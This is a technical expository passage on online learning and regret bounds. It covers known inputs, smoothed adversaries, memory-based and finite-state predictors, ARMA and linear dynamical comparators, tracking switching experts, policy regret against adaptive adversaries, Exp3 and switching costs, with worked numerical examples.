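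### Inputs known in advance

If the complexity does not go to zero, no procedure can guarantee that the learner's average regret does, so for thresholds the rules of the game have to change. One change is to give the learner the list of inputs x_1, …, x_T before the first round, while the adversary still chooses the labels. Hanneke, Moran and Shafer (2023), in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning*, give the example of an airport that has to plan its passport-control shifts knowing the flight schedule but not which days will be busy.

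If the list of inputs is known in advance, an infinite class reduces to a finite one, because only the labels on those inputs matter. Thresholds produce at most T + 1 patterns of labels on T inputs. If one threshold is perfect, a majority vote of the patterns that fit the labels seen so far makes at most 13 errors over 10,000 rounds, the same bound as for any 10,001 experts. An adversary that lists the inputs in bisecting order can force any deterministic learner to make 13 errors.

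A class with VC dimension d produces at most (eT/d)^d patterns on T inputs, for T ≥ d. Hanneke and colleagues show that, when some rule in the class makes no errors, the worst-case number of errors is T if the VC dimension is infinite, of order ln T if only the Littlestone dimension is infinite, and bounded if both are finite.

If no rule is perfect, the regret has a lower bound of order √(dT) and an upper bound of order √(dT ln(T/d)). The logarithm is unnecessary, because with known inputs every rule is a static expert, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's earlier bound for static experts is of order √(dT). Their exact formula gives a minimax regret of about 79 for thresholds over 10,000 rounds, compared with 40 for two constant experts.

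When a class has finite Littlestone dimension d and some rule in it is perfect, knowing the list of inputs in advance can help the learner only up to a point. Chase, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* that the adversary can still force on the order of √d errors, and that for some classes the learner need not make more than that. This settled a question that had been open for 30 years. The adversary in their proof starts with 2^d rules and a list of about 2^√d inputs that is sure to identify a single rule by the end. It contradicts the learner only when each label is given by at least a fraction 2^(−√d) of the surviving rules, and otherwise chooses the majority label. Each forced error divides the number of surviving rules by at most 2^√d, and the other rounds remove few rules in total, so getting from 2^d rules to one takes about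 √d errors.

The learner benefits from knowing the list in advance. Chase and colleagues note that an adversary who fixes the inputs beforehand but reveals them one at a time is essentially as strong as before. In the threshold example, the adversary can toss all the coins first and write down the inputs that the bisection would produce.

### Slightly random inputs

A learner rarely has a complete list of future inputs. In *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026) treat known and adversarial inputs as special cases of a wider problem, in which the inputs come from some random process in a given family. A larger family makes the problem harder.

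*Smoothed analysis* covers the range between independent and arbitrary inputs. In each round the adversary picks a distribution, which may depend on all earlier rounds, and draws the input from it, while the labels remain arbitrary. The only restriction on the distribution is that a set with probability q under a fixed *base distribution* has probability at most q/σ under the adversary's. With σ = 1 the inputs are independent draws from the base distribution, and as σ approaches zero the restriction disappears.

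This is enough to stop the bisection. Suppose the base distribution is uniform on [0,1] and σ = 0.01, so the adversary must spread each input over a total length of at least 0.01. After seven halvings, the interval of thresholds that still fit is shorter than 0.01, and some inputs fall outside it. From then on, each halving takes roughly twice as many rounds as the one before.

A learner who knows the base distribution can go back to a fixed grid. With a million evenly spaced thresholds, an input falls between a given threshold and the grid point just below it with probability at most 0.0001, so this happens at most once on average in 10,000 rounds. Exponential weights over the grid have regret of at most 263, so the expected regret against any threshold named in advance is at most 264. If the threshold is chosen in hindsight, the bound rises by less than ten. More generally, finite VC dimension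 is enough for learning from smoothed inputs. *Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression* (2025) reviews the corresponding results for real-valued rules. When the learner knows the base distribution, the regret bounds usually depend on 1/σ only through its logarithm.

Knowing the base distribution is a strong requirement, since ordinary statistical learning does not need to know the distribution of its data. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) gives a procedure that does not need this knowledge and has regret of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. The regret now grows with the square root of 1/σ because the learner can no longer prepare a grid and has to discover each region as inputs arrive there. This dependence is unavoidable in general, since Blanchard shows that for some class of VC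 dimension 1, with σ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, a learner without this knowledge can be forced to make at least 83 errors in expectation, even if one rule in the class is perfect.

Blanchard's procedure builds finite approximations to the class recursively and is not designed for fast computation. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, show that following a perturbed leader also works. In each round the learner draws a new standard normal variable for every past example. A rule's noise is the sum of these variables, each multiplied by the rule's prediction on that example, and the learner follows the rule with the smallest sum of losses and noise. As in Hannan's procedure, the total noise grows like √t. The learner solves one optimisation problem per round and does not need to know the base distribution, σ or T. Its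 regret is of order d√(T/σ), up to logarithmic factors, which exceeds the optimum by a factor of √d. Hazan and Koren showed in 2016 that access to an optimiser for such problems does not make learning tractable for arbitrary inputs, even with a finite class.

These guarantees are weak when σ is small. For σ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, √(T/σ) is 1,000, before any constants or logarithmic factors. The assumption can also fail in practice. For instance, if prices keep reaching new levels, there may be no single base distribution that gives those levels enough probability.

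A bounded density is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) studies which restrictions on the input distributions make a class learnable. For some classes of VC dimension 1, a restriction that is enough against an oblivious adversary is not enough against an adaptive one. For linear classifiers, which divide a space of any dimension with a flat boundary, the same restriction is needed against both adversaries. They are learnable exactly when thresholds are learnable on the projection of the inputs onto every line.

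## Serially correlated sequences: comparators that use the past

When observations are correlated, statisticians treat the sample as smaller than it is. In the simplest autoregressive model, if neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.9, then 10,000 of them determine the mean about as precisely as 526 independent ones. Regret bounds need no correction for correlation, because the proof holds for every sequence, including any that a dependent random process could produce. With ten experts, the bound over 10,000 rounds is 107 whether the losses are independent, trending or cyclical. Haussler and colleagues let experts base their forecasts on past outcomes and on each other's forecasts, and the upper bounds still depend only on the number of experts.

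Correlation does affect whether the benchmark is worth matching. Suppose the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, … for 10,000 rounds, with loss 1 for each error. The experts "always 0" and "always 1" both err 5,000 times. Exponential weights over these two experts has a regret of only about 30, but its expected loss is about 5,030, slightly worse than random guessing. A rule that predicts the opposite of the last outcome errs at most once. If the learner includes this rule as a third expert, the guaranteed loss falls to 75, but the learner has to know in advance which rule to include.

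### One learner for each recent pattern

The learner can instead compete with every rule that bases its prediction on the last k outcomes. There are S = 2^k possible patterns of k outcomes, and a rule assigns a prediction of 0 or 1 to each.

1. Set up S separate copies of exponential weights, one per pattern, each with the experts "always 0" and "always 1".
2. In each round, look up the last k outcomes and predict with the copy for that pattern.
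3. After seeing the outcome, update that copy only.

Suppose pattern s comes up T_s times. The usual bound for its copy is (ln 2)/η + ηT_s/8. The T_s add up to T, so the total regret is at most

S (ln 2)/η + ηT/8,

and choosing η = √(8 S ln 2 / T) gives

regret ≤ √(S T ln 2 / 2).

The best prediction can differ between patterns, so this bounds the regret against the best of all 2^S rules. This is also exactly the bound for exponential weights over 2^S experts, and the two procedures are identical. A rule's weight is a product with one factor for each pattern, so the factors for every pattern except the current one cancel when the learner computes its probabilities. With ten past outcomes, the learner can store 1,024 pairs of weights instead of weights for about 10^308 experts.

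On the alternating sequence, the version that uses one past outcome has an expected loss of about 42, compared with 5,030 for the version without memory.

### Choosing the memory length

| Past outcomes used | Patterns | Regret bound, 10,000 rounds | Rounds needed for 0.01 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 59 | 3,466 |
| 1 | 2 | 83 | 6,931 |
| 3 | 8 | 167 | 27,726 |
| 5 | 32 | 333 | 110,904 |
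| 10 | 1,024 | 1,884 | 3.5 million |
| 13 | 8,192 | 5,328 | 28 million |

Each extra past outcome multiplies the bound by √2 and doubles the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy. With 13 past outcomes and 10,000 rounds, the guarantee is worse than that of a coin toss, which has an expected loss of 5,000 on every sequence.

Using one more past outcome improves the guarantee if it lowers the best rule's errors by more than it raises the regret bound. Going from one to two past outcomes has to save 35 errors, and going from nine to ten has to save 552. But a low error count for the best rule in hindsight isn't reliable evidence of real structure in the sequence. On 10,000 fair coin tosses, every learner makes 5,000 errors on average, yet the best rule with ten past outcomes makes only about 3,700, because it is chosen after the tosses and predicts whichever result followed each of the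 1,024 patterns more often. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of about 1,300 against this class.

A fairer comparison uses the losses of the learning procedures themselves. The learner can automate this by running the procedure for every memory length k from 0 to 10 and treating the 11 procedures as experts in a second layer of exponential weights. This layer adds at most 110 to the regret. For each k, the learner's loss is therefore at most the number of errors made by the best rule of length k, plus the bound in the table, plus 110. For the alternating sequence, this guarantees at most 194 errors without anyone having to choose k.

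### Finite-state predictors and Lempel–Ziv parsing

A rule with fixed memory cannot use outcomes more than k rounds old. A *finite-state predictor* can retain older information. It has S internal states, moves to a new state after each outcome according to a fixed table, and makes a fixed prediction in each state. The rules above are the special case in which the state is the last k outcomes. A binary predictor with four states has 4^8 possible transition tables and 2^4 possible assignments of predictions, so there are about a million such predictors. A learner could list them all and run exponential weights over them, with regret of at most 263 over 10,000 rounds. With 16 states there are about 10^43 predictors, too many to list.

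Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992), in *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences*, avoid the list by proving that a long enough fixed memory does nearly as well as any finite-state predictor. For every binary sequence, the error rate of the best rule with k past outcomes exceeds that of the best S-state predictor by at most

√(ln S / (2(k + 1))).

The predictor's current state is determined by its state j rounds ago and the j outcomes since. Its advantage over a rule that sees only those j outcomes must therefore come from the old state, which carries at most ln S nats of information. By the chain rule for entropy, the information that the old state adds about the next outcome, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k, is at most ln S, so for some j it is at most ln S/(k + 1). An additional I nats of information can lower the error rate by at most √(I/2).

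The theorem is mainly of asymptotic interest. Even for two states, reducing the gap to 0.01 requires about 3,500 past outcomes, and a table of all their possible patterns would be too large to build.

Since no fixed k is enough for every finite-state predictor, Feder and colleagues let the memory grow with the data. One method lengthens it by one outcome whenever enough data has accumulated, so k can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. The other uses the parsing step of the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm, which cuts the sequence into phrases, each the shortest string that is not already a phrase. The sequence 0010101000100, for example, starts with the phrases 0, 01, 010 and 1. The learner keeps a separate predictor for each string it may have read since the current phrase began. Common strings become the beginnings of longer phrases, so the memory lengthens where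 there is enough data to support it.

This method eventually matches the error rate of the best finite-state predictor on every infinite sequence. But its gap to a rule of fixed memory shrinks only like 1/√(ln T), which is far slower than 1/√T. *Universal Schemes for Sequential Decision from Individual Data Sequences* (Merhav and Feder, 1993) extends the comparison between finite-state machines and fixed memory from error counts to other losses that add up over the rounds.

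How well a sequence compresses limits how well it can be predicted, but does not determine it. Suppose finite-state methods can compress a binary sequence to half its length and no further. According to Feder and colleagues, the best finite-state error rate is then between 11% and 25%. It is 25% if half the rounds are perfectly predictable and the rest resemble fair coin tosses, and 11% if every state has the same error rate.

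Much stronger bounds hold for highly repetitive sequences. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) introduced a predictor based on a different parsing rule, LZ77, in which a phrase is either a new symbol or the longest string that has occurred before. The predictor looks up every earlier occurrence of the current phrase and predicts the symbol that most often came next. If it errs, the actual symbol followed at most half of those occurrences, so each error at least halves the number of places that still match. *Efficient Lempel-Ziv Prediction with the Run-Length BWT* (Avnery, 2026) states the resulting bound as z(log₂ T + 1) errors for a sequence with z phrases, and gives a version whose update time grows only with the logarithms of z and ln T.

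The alternating sequence has three phrases (0, 1 and everything after), so the predictor makes at most 42 errors in 10,000 rounds. The predictor is deterministic, which is consistent with the earlier result that deterministic learners can have regret of T/2. An adversary that contradicts every prediction produces a sequence with many phrases, and once z reaches 350, the bound exceeds the 5,000 expected errors of a coin toss.

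All these methods need the number of patterns S to be small compared with T. If S = aT for some constant a, the pattern-wise bound is T√(a ln 2 / 2), so the bound per round does not shrink as T grows. *Context trees* use longer patterns in some places and shorter ones in others. *On context-tree prediction of individual sequences* proves that no predictor can match the best context tree on all sequences when the number of contexts grows in proportion to T.

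### Linear rules

Competing with a table of patterns leads to high regret because the table allows any prediction after any pattern. Linear rules are more restricted, so they can use a longer memory for the same regret. An *autoregressive* expert forecasts θ_1 z_{t−1} + … + θ_k z_{t−k}, a weighted sum of the last k outcomes. *Competing With Strategies* (Han, Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2013) studies regret against infinite classes of experts that use the past. For outcomes in [−1,1], a loss that is linear in the forecast, and coefficients whose squares sum to at most 1, the regret is of order √(kT). Gradient descent on the coefficients achieves this. The past outcomes are known at the time of the forecast, so each round's loss is linear in the coefficients, as in ordinary online linear optimisation.

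With k = T, the bound √(kT) equals T, which is too large to be useful. The learner can still use the whole past if the absolute values of the coefficients sum to at most 1. A linear loss is then smallest at a corner of the set of coefficients, where the expert copies a single past outcome or its negative. There are at most 2T such corners, so for T = 10,000 exponential weights needs at most 20,000 experts and has regret of at most 445, including the factor of 2 for losses in [−1,1].

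Han and colleagues remove the remaining logarithm for a related class, in which each coefficient depends on the round an outcome occurred in rather than on its lag, so the forecast in round t is Σ_{i<t} θ_i z_i. The sequential Rademacher complexity of this class reduces to the largest partial sum of a single random walk, which is of order √T, whereas the standard analysis of mirror descent (a generalisation of gradient descent) gives √(T ln T). In each round, their procedure simulates the future with three random numbers and takes constant time.

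The same framework covers experts that are themselves statistical procedures. One example is *regularised least squares*, a regression that penalises coefficients for their distance from a starting point. Each choice of starting point and penalty defines an expert. If the penalty is at least λ, the minimax regret under square loss is of order √(T ln(T/λ)), so λ can be as small as 1/T with little increase in regret. A learner that achieves this regret does almost as well as the best-tuned regression, even if the regression model is wrong. The proof does not supply an efficient algorithm.

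### Moving averages and hidden states

Time-series analysts often add past noise terms to an autoregression. An *ARMA* model (autoregressive moving average) has the form

X_t = Σ_i α_i X_{t−i} + Σ_j β_j ε_{t−j} + ε_t,

with k coefficients α_i, q coefficients β_j and noise ε_t. The learner never observes the noise, so it cannot compute an ARMA model's forecast even when it knows the coefficients.

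*Online Learning for Time Series Prediction* (Anava, Hazan and colleagues, 2013) describes a learner that competes with ARMA models. It forecasts with a plain autoregression on the last k + m outcomes and adjusts its coefficients every round. The extra m outcomes replace the ARMA model's noise terms. If the absolute values of the noise coefficients β_j sum to less than 1 − ε, the influence of older outcomes decays geometrically, so m only has to grow like ln T. For one noise term (q = 1) and T = 10,000 rounds, with the constants for loss and noise equal to 1, m is 14 if 1 − ε is 0.5 and 88 if it is 0.9.

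The first two theorems of Anava and colleagues assume that the noise terms are independent with mean zero, though their distributions may differ. Then the regret against the ARMA model with the lowest expected loss is of order √T for convex losses. For square loss, they give k ln T + q ln² T. The constants they list seem to imply a somewhat higher power of the logarithm, but in either case regret per round goes to zero quickly.

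The theorem for adversarial noise makes a weaker comparison. An adversary fixes coefficients α′ and β′ and then chooses each ε_t freely. The regret bounds have the same form but hold only against the forecasts made with α′ and β′, which need not be the best coefficients in hindsight. This benchmark can be very poor. If the signal alternates between 0.9 and −0.9, for example, the adversary can set all the coefficients to zero and treat the entire signal as noise. The benchmark then forecasts 0 in every round, with an average squared loss of 0.81, although the negative of the last value is a perfect forecast.

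Anava and colleagues explain that competing with the best ARMA model is impossible here because any coefficients fit any signal when the noise is arbitrary. Their procedure would nevertheless find the perfect forecast in this example. The first step of the proof compares the procedure with the best fixed autoregression on k + m outcomes, and that step holds for every bounded sequence.

A *linear dynamical predictor* keeps a hidden state h, a vector that it updates by h_{t+1} = A h_t + B y_t after outcome y_t, and it forecasts C h_t. The Kalman filter, once its gain has settled, has this form. Starting from a zero state and substituting repeatedly gives the forecast

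Σ_{i≥1} C A^{i−1} B y_{t−i},

an autoregression whose coefficients depend on A, B and C in a complicated way. The learner can ignore that dependence. Suppose the outcomes lie in [−1,1], the loss is the distance from the forecast, and the coefficient on y_{t−i} is at most ρ^{i−1} in size for some ρ < 1. Three steps then give a regret bound against all such predictors.

1. Drop all outcomes more than m rounds old. This changes each forecast by at most ρ^m/(1 − ρ), so with m = ln(T/(1 − ρ))/ln(1/ρ), rounded up, it costs at most 1 over the whole game.
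2. The absolute values of the remaining coefficients sum to at most W = 1/(1 − ρ). As before, the corners of this set are 2m experts, each using a single past outcome.
3. Replace the loss with its slope at the learner's current forecast. For a convex loss this can only raise the regret, and exponential weights over the corners now applies.

The regret is at most W√(2T ln(2m)) + 1. For 10,000 rounds and ρ = 0.5, the learner uses 15 past outcomes and the bound is 523. For ρ = 0.9, it uses 110 and the bound is 3,285, which is large given that always forecasting 0 loses at most 10,000. Most of the increase comes from the larger W. The bound does not depend on the size of the hidden state, but the argument fails as ρ approaches 1 and the predictor's memory stops fading.

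### Changing regimes

Sometimes the best expert changes. Suppose the first of two experts is always right for 5,000 rounds and always wrong for the next 5,000, and the second does the reverse. Both lose 5,000 in total. Exponential weights also loses about 5,000, because after the change it keeps following the first expert until the two experts' total losses are equal. Its regret against the best single expert is almost zero, yet a learner who switched experts once, after round 5,000, would have lost nothing.

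Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, compete with sequences of experts that switch a limited number of times. Their *fixed-share* procedure adds one step to exponential weights. After each loss update has produced probabilities v(i), the learner sets

p_{t+1}(i) = (1 − α) v(i) + α/N.

No expert's probability ever falls below α/N, so a newly good expert can recover quickly. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove that against any sequence of experts with m switches, the regret is at most

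(1/η) [ln N + m ln(N/α) + (T − 1 − m) ln(1/(1 − α))] + ηT/8.

Each switch adds about (1/η) ln(N/α) to the regret bound, which is the loss needed to raise an expert from the minimum probability. The third term in the brackets comes from sharing in rounds without a switch. Setting α = m/(T − 1) balances these two contributions.

For ten experts, 10,000 rounds and four switches, the best η is about 0.19. Each switch then adds 52 to the regret bound, which totals 484. Treating each of the roughly 3 × 10^19 possible schedules as an expert would give a bound of 473, only 11 lower than fixed share achieves with ten weights. If the four switches were evenly spaced and the learner knew when they would happen, restarting exponential weights at each switch would give a bound of 240. For the two experts that trade places after 5,000 rounds, the fixed-share bound is 241.

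For mixable losses, the term ηT/8 disappears, as it did in the case without switching. Under square loss, the bound in the ten-expert example falls from 484 to about 23. Herbster and Warmuth give a bound of order m ln n + m ln(T/m) for n experts.

The best α depends on the number of switches, which the learner rarely knows. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, tunes it automatically under logarithmic loss. The extra loss is the same as for learning the bias of a coin, but the memory grows in proportion to nT. The lengths of the segments also matter. *Online Convex Optimisation* (2024) describes an algorithm with regret of the order of the sum of the square roots of the segment lengths. This sum is 224 for five segments of 2,000 rounds, and 138 for one segment of 9,600 rounds and four of 100. The usual bound is the same in both cases because it depends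 only on the number of segments.

Fixed share also controls regret over shorter periods. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that, with N experts and tuning for windows of up to τ rounds, its regret on every such window is at most √((τ/2) ln(eNτ)). For ten experts and windows of 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 71. The ordinary regret bound limits only total regret, so a learner can meet it by offsetting a very bad window with good ones.

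### Adversaries that can only move slowly

Correlation can also make the problem easier, if the learner knows that losses change gradually. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, compute what a learner can guarantee when the adversary has to respect such a limit. If no expert's loss changes by more than δ from one round to the next, the minimax regret is at most

2δ√(2T ln N).

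For ten experts, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 21, compared with 107 for exponential weights without the restriction. Under the restriction, losses can still drift from 0 to 1 in 20 rounds. The same bound holds if each loss must instead stay within δ of that expert's average loss so far, which rules out a long drift but allows sharper moves around the average.

The learner must know δ in advance, and the proof shows only that a suitable strategy exists. A natural way to use the restriction is to count the latest losses twice when setting the probabilities, with the second count serving as a forecast of the next losses. The restriction applies to the losses, not the process behind them. Daily rain may be strongly correlated, but if a forecaster's loss is always 0 or 1, it can still change from one to the other between consecutive days.

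### When the data come from a random process

Suppose now that the outcomes come from a random process, with any dependence among them. The regret bound applies to the losses that occurred, but a statistician may care more about the *conditional expected loss*, which is the expected loss in each round given everything that happened before it.

Fix an expert i. Let e_t be the learner's expected loss over its own draw in round t, minus expert i's loss, and let c_t be the conditional expectation of e_t given the past. The difference c_t − e_t has mean zero given the past, so these differences form what probabilists call a martingale difference sequence. Since e_t lies in [−1,1], the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality applies. Allowing for all N experts at once gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

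Σ_t c_t ≤ Σ_t e_t + √(2T ln(N/δ)) for every expert i.

The first sum on the right is at most the regret bound. With ten experts, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the total is 107 + 326 = 433. So with probability at least 95%, the learner's conditional expected loss, averaged over the rounds played, is within 0.044 of the best expert's. The argument doesn't require the sequence to be stationary or its correlations to decay.

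This average covers only the rounds already played. If losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the result also applies to future rounds. The learner can stop updating after 10,000 rounds, pick one of its past distributions p_t at random and use it from then on, with an expected loss per round at most 0.011 above the best expert's. This reasoning fails when losses are dependent, because c_t can be different in every round. In the example where two experts trade places, a learner using exponential weights has almost all its probability on the first expert after round 5,000 and loses almost 1 in the next round. Nothing in the first 5,000 rounds distinguishes that process from one in which the first expert stays perfect.

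A claim about the next round needs an assumption about how the process continues, such as a limit on how fast the conditional expected losses can change. Stationarity alone is not enough. If a fair coin decides the first outcome and the outcomes alternate from then on, the process is stationary and "always 1" has an average loss of 1/2, but the last outcome determines whether its loss in the next round is 0 or 1.

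## When the environment reacts to the decisions

The regret bound for exponential weights holds even if the outcomes depend on the learner's earlier choices. But in that case, small regret no longer means that the learner did nearly as well as it would have by following the best expert from the start.

Suppose a shop charges a high or a low price each day, and its rival copies the shop's price from the day before. The table gives the shop's loss, measured as missed profit.

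| Rival's price today | Shop charges high | Shop charges low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Low | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Whatever the rival charges, the shop loses 0.2 less that day by charging the low price. Exponential weights therefore soon settles on the low price, the rival follows, and the shop loses 0.8 a day. Its regret over 10,000 days is only about 29. But if the shop had always charged the high price, it would have lost 0.4 a day, or about 3,940 less in total.

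The regret calculation changes the shop's price on each day but leaves the rival's price as it was. If the shop had always charged the high price, the rival would have too.

### Policy regret

Let f_t(x_1, …, x_t) be the loss in round t if the learner has taken actions x_1 to x_t. A list of such functions, fixed before play begins, can describe any adversary, because it contains the adversary's reaction to every possible history. The learner's ordinary regret against action y is the expected value of

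Σ_t [f_t(X_1, …, X_t) − f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y)],

where X_t is the action it actually took. The second term slips y into a history that would have been different if the learner had been playing y. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this comparison has no clear meaning when the adversary reacts. They propose *policy regret* instead:

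E[Σ_t f_t(X_1, …, X_t)] − min_y Σ_t f_t(y, …, y).

The comparator now plays y from the first round and incurs the losses that doing so would have produced. The two measures are the same for an oblivious adversary.

A learner can keep ordinary regret low by making the alternatives worse. Suppose that after one particular action, every action has a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner who repeats that action loses 1 in every round after the first. Ordinary regret evaluates the alternatives on the same history, so they also lose 1 in each of those rounds. The learner's regret stops growing, even though the action it repeats may be the worst one available.

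### Why unlimited memory defeats every learner

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every adaptive adversary. In their example, every action has zero loss in round 1. If the learner's first action is a particular action y, every action has a loss of 1 in every later round. Otherwise, all later losses are zero.

Suppose an adversary picks an action y, and the learner loses 1 in every round after the first if it started with y, and nothing otherwise. Ordinary regret is zero because the current choice never affects the loss in that round. But if the learner starts with y with probability p, its expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), while playing any other action throughout would have lost nothing. The adversary knows the learner's procedure and can pick the most likely first action as y, so with N actions p is at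 least 1/N. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, policy regret is at least about 5,000. Seeing the losses of all actions does not help, because the learner must choose its first action before seeing any of them.

Exp3, a popular procedure described below, has ordinary regret of order √T even against adaptive adversaries. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) points out that this does not contradict the theorem, because policy regret is a different quantity. An adversary can make Exp3's policy regret grow in proportion to T by simulating the procedure and setting each action's loss equal to the probability the simulation currently gives it. The probabilities then become nearly equal, so with ten actions the learner loses about 0.1 per round. If the learner had played any single action in every round, its average loss would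 have gone to zero.

A positive result therefore needs some limit on the reactions. The usual limit is a memory of m rounds, meaning the loss in round t depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. For the shop's rival, m is 1. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead allows unlimited memory but requires the total size of the reactions to be at most of order √T.

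### Holding each action for a block

If the environment's reactions depend only on the last m rounds, the learner can find out an action's long-run effect by repeating it for a while. Arora, Dekel and Tewari use this to turn any procedure with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret.

1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ greater than m.
2. At the start of each block, ask the procedure for one action and play it throughout the block.
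3. At the end, report the average loss over the block to the procedure as if it came from a single round.

Let R(J) be the procedure's regret bound for J rounds. It plays T/τ rounds, one per block, and each stands for τ real rounds, so its regret amounts to at most τR(T/τ) in the original losses. This figure compares the learner with an action y slipped in for one whole block after the learner's actual earlier actions. From round m + 1 of the block, the environment remembers nothing but y, so the losses are exactly those of a learner who has always played y. Only the first m rounds can differ, by at most 1 each, which adds up to Tm/τ over all blocks. An incomplete block at the end costs at most τ. Hence

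policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

With T = 1,000,000 and τ = 100, there are 10,000 blocks and no rounds left over. Exponential weights over ten experts has R(10,000) = 107, so the first term is about 10,700. The second term is 10,000m. For m = 1, policy regret is at most about 20,700, or 0.021 per round. Ordinary regret over the same rounds would be at most 1,073.

Longer blocks raise the first term and lower the second. When R(J) is of order √J, the best τ grows like the cube root of T and the bound like T^(2/3). The learner can choose τ without knowing m, but the bound is then proportional to m. If the learner knows m and lengthens the blocks accordingly, the bound grows only like the cube root of m. For m = 10, blocks of 700 rounds give a bound of about 43,000, compared with 111,000 for blocks of 100.

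In the shop example, a block of 100 days at the high price has an average loss of at most 0.406, even if the rival starts with a low price. A block at the low price has an average loss of at least 0.794. Comparing block averages therefore gives the correct ranking of the two prices, while daily comparisons reverse it.

Merhav, Ordentlich and colleagues had obtained the T^(2/3) rate a decade earlier, using exponential weighting, in *On Sequential Strategies for Loss Functions with Memory* (2002). They assumed full information, meaning that the learner observes the outcomes and knows how losses depend on past actions, so it can calculate what every expert would have lost. The 10,700 above relies on the same assumption, which usually doesn't hold for a shop because it knows only what it earned at the price it charged.

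### Exp3 and partial feedback

When the learner sees only its own loss, it faces the multi-armed bandit problem. Exponential weights needs a loss for every action, so the learner has to estimate the missing ones. The Exp3 procedure, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, divides the observed loss by the probability of having chosen that action and sets all the other estimates to zero:

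estimate for i = ℓ_t(i)/p_t(i) if the learner chose i, and 0 otherwise.

If an action has probability 0.1 and loss 0.6, its estimated loss is 6 in one round out of ten and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.6. The estimates are right on average for every action, however rarely the learner tries it. The learner then runs exponential weights on these estimates.

The price is extra noise. Estimates can be far greater than 1, so Hoeffding's lemma no longer gives a useful bound. The inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, which holds for every x ≥ 0, takes its place in the proof and gives

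regret ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/2) Σ_t Σ_i p_t(i) × (estimate for i)²

in expectation. The square of an estimate is ℓ_t(i)²/p_t(i)² with probability p_t(i), so the inner sum has expected value Σ_i ℓ_t(i)², which is at most N. With η = √(2 ln N / (TN)), the bound becomes √(2TN ln N).

For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this is 679, compared with 107 when the learner sees all losses. Auer and colleagues' original version uses rewards instead of losses and mixes in some uniform exploration, because an action with poor early rewards might otherwise go untried after it becomes good. Their constant is 2.63 instead of √2. They also prove that every procedure has regret of at least order √(TN) on some sequence. Partial feedback therefore multiplies ordinary regret by about √N but does not change the rate in T.

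Exp3 also works with blocks, because it uses only the average loss of the action held in each block. For ten actions, a million rounds and τ = 100, using Exp3 raises the first term of the policy regret bound from 10,700 to 67,900, but the bound still grows as T^(2/3).

### Switching costs

The simplest reaction to past decisions is a penalty for switching actions. An investor may pay a fixed commission for every trade, and a factory may have to reconfigure a production line. If each switch adds 1 to the loss, the loss depends on the current action and the previous one, so m = 1.

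If the learner sees all losses, a charge for each change of decision does not change the rate at which regret grows. Kalai and Vempala's lazy version of the perturbed leader changes its decision only about √T times, and its total regret, including the charges, is of order √T. With partial feedback, keeping the same decision throughout each block of rounds gives regret of order T^(2/3). *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves that no procedure can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

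Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir had given the basic argument, though with losses that could drift outside any fixed range. Suppose the losses of two actions rise and fall together in a random walk, with one action always better by T^(−1/3). A learner that stays with one action sees only the random walk, which looks the same whether that action is the better or the worse. It can find out which is better only by switching and comparing the losses just before and after. For a million rounds, the gap is 0.01 and the walk's steps have a standard deviation of 1, so finding the better action takes about 10,000 switches, which add 10,000 to the learner's loss. A learner that switches much less often is essentially guessing, and loses an extra 0.01 in half of the rounds, or 5,000 in total.

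An ordinary random walk soon leaves the interval [0,1]. If the noise were independent in every round, the losses would stay in range, but the learner could play each action for one long stretch and compare the averages after a single switch. Dekel and colleagues construct a process between these extremes. The common part of the losses in round t equals its value in an earlier round plus new noise. The earlier round's number is t with the last 1 in its binary form changed to a 0. Round 180, for example, builds on round 176, which builds on 160, which builds on 128. The value in round 180 is a sum of four noise terms instead of 180. In a million rounds, no value is a sum of more than 20 terms, which keeps the losses in range, and a single switch can reveal the gap in at most 20 comparisons.

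Their lower bound is N^(1/3) T^(2/3)/(100 log₂ T). For two actions and a million rounds it equals only about 6, so the theorem is useful for the rate at which regret grows but not for games of this length. It also implies that any procedure with ordinary regret of order √T under partial feedback, such as Exp3, can be forced to switch actions in order T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. If each switch costs c instead of 1, regret grows as the cube root of c.

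This result depends on serial correlation in the losses, which did not affect the regret bounds when the learner saw all losses. If the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the learner can proceed in stages of increasing length, playing each remaining action in one unbroken stretch per stage and dropping the actions that are clearly worse. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir's version has regret only slightly above order √T, and for two actions and a million rounds it has five stages and at most ten switches.

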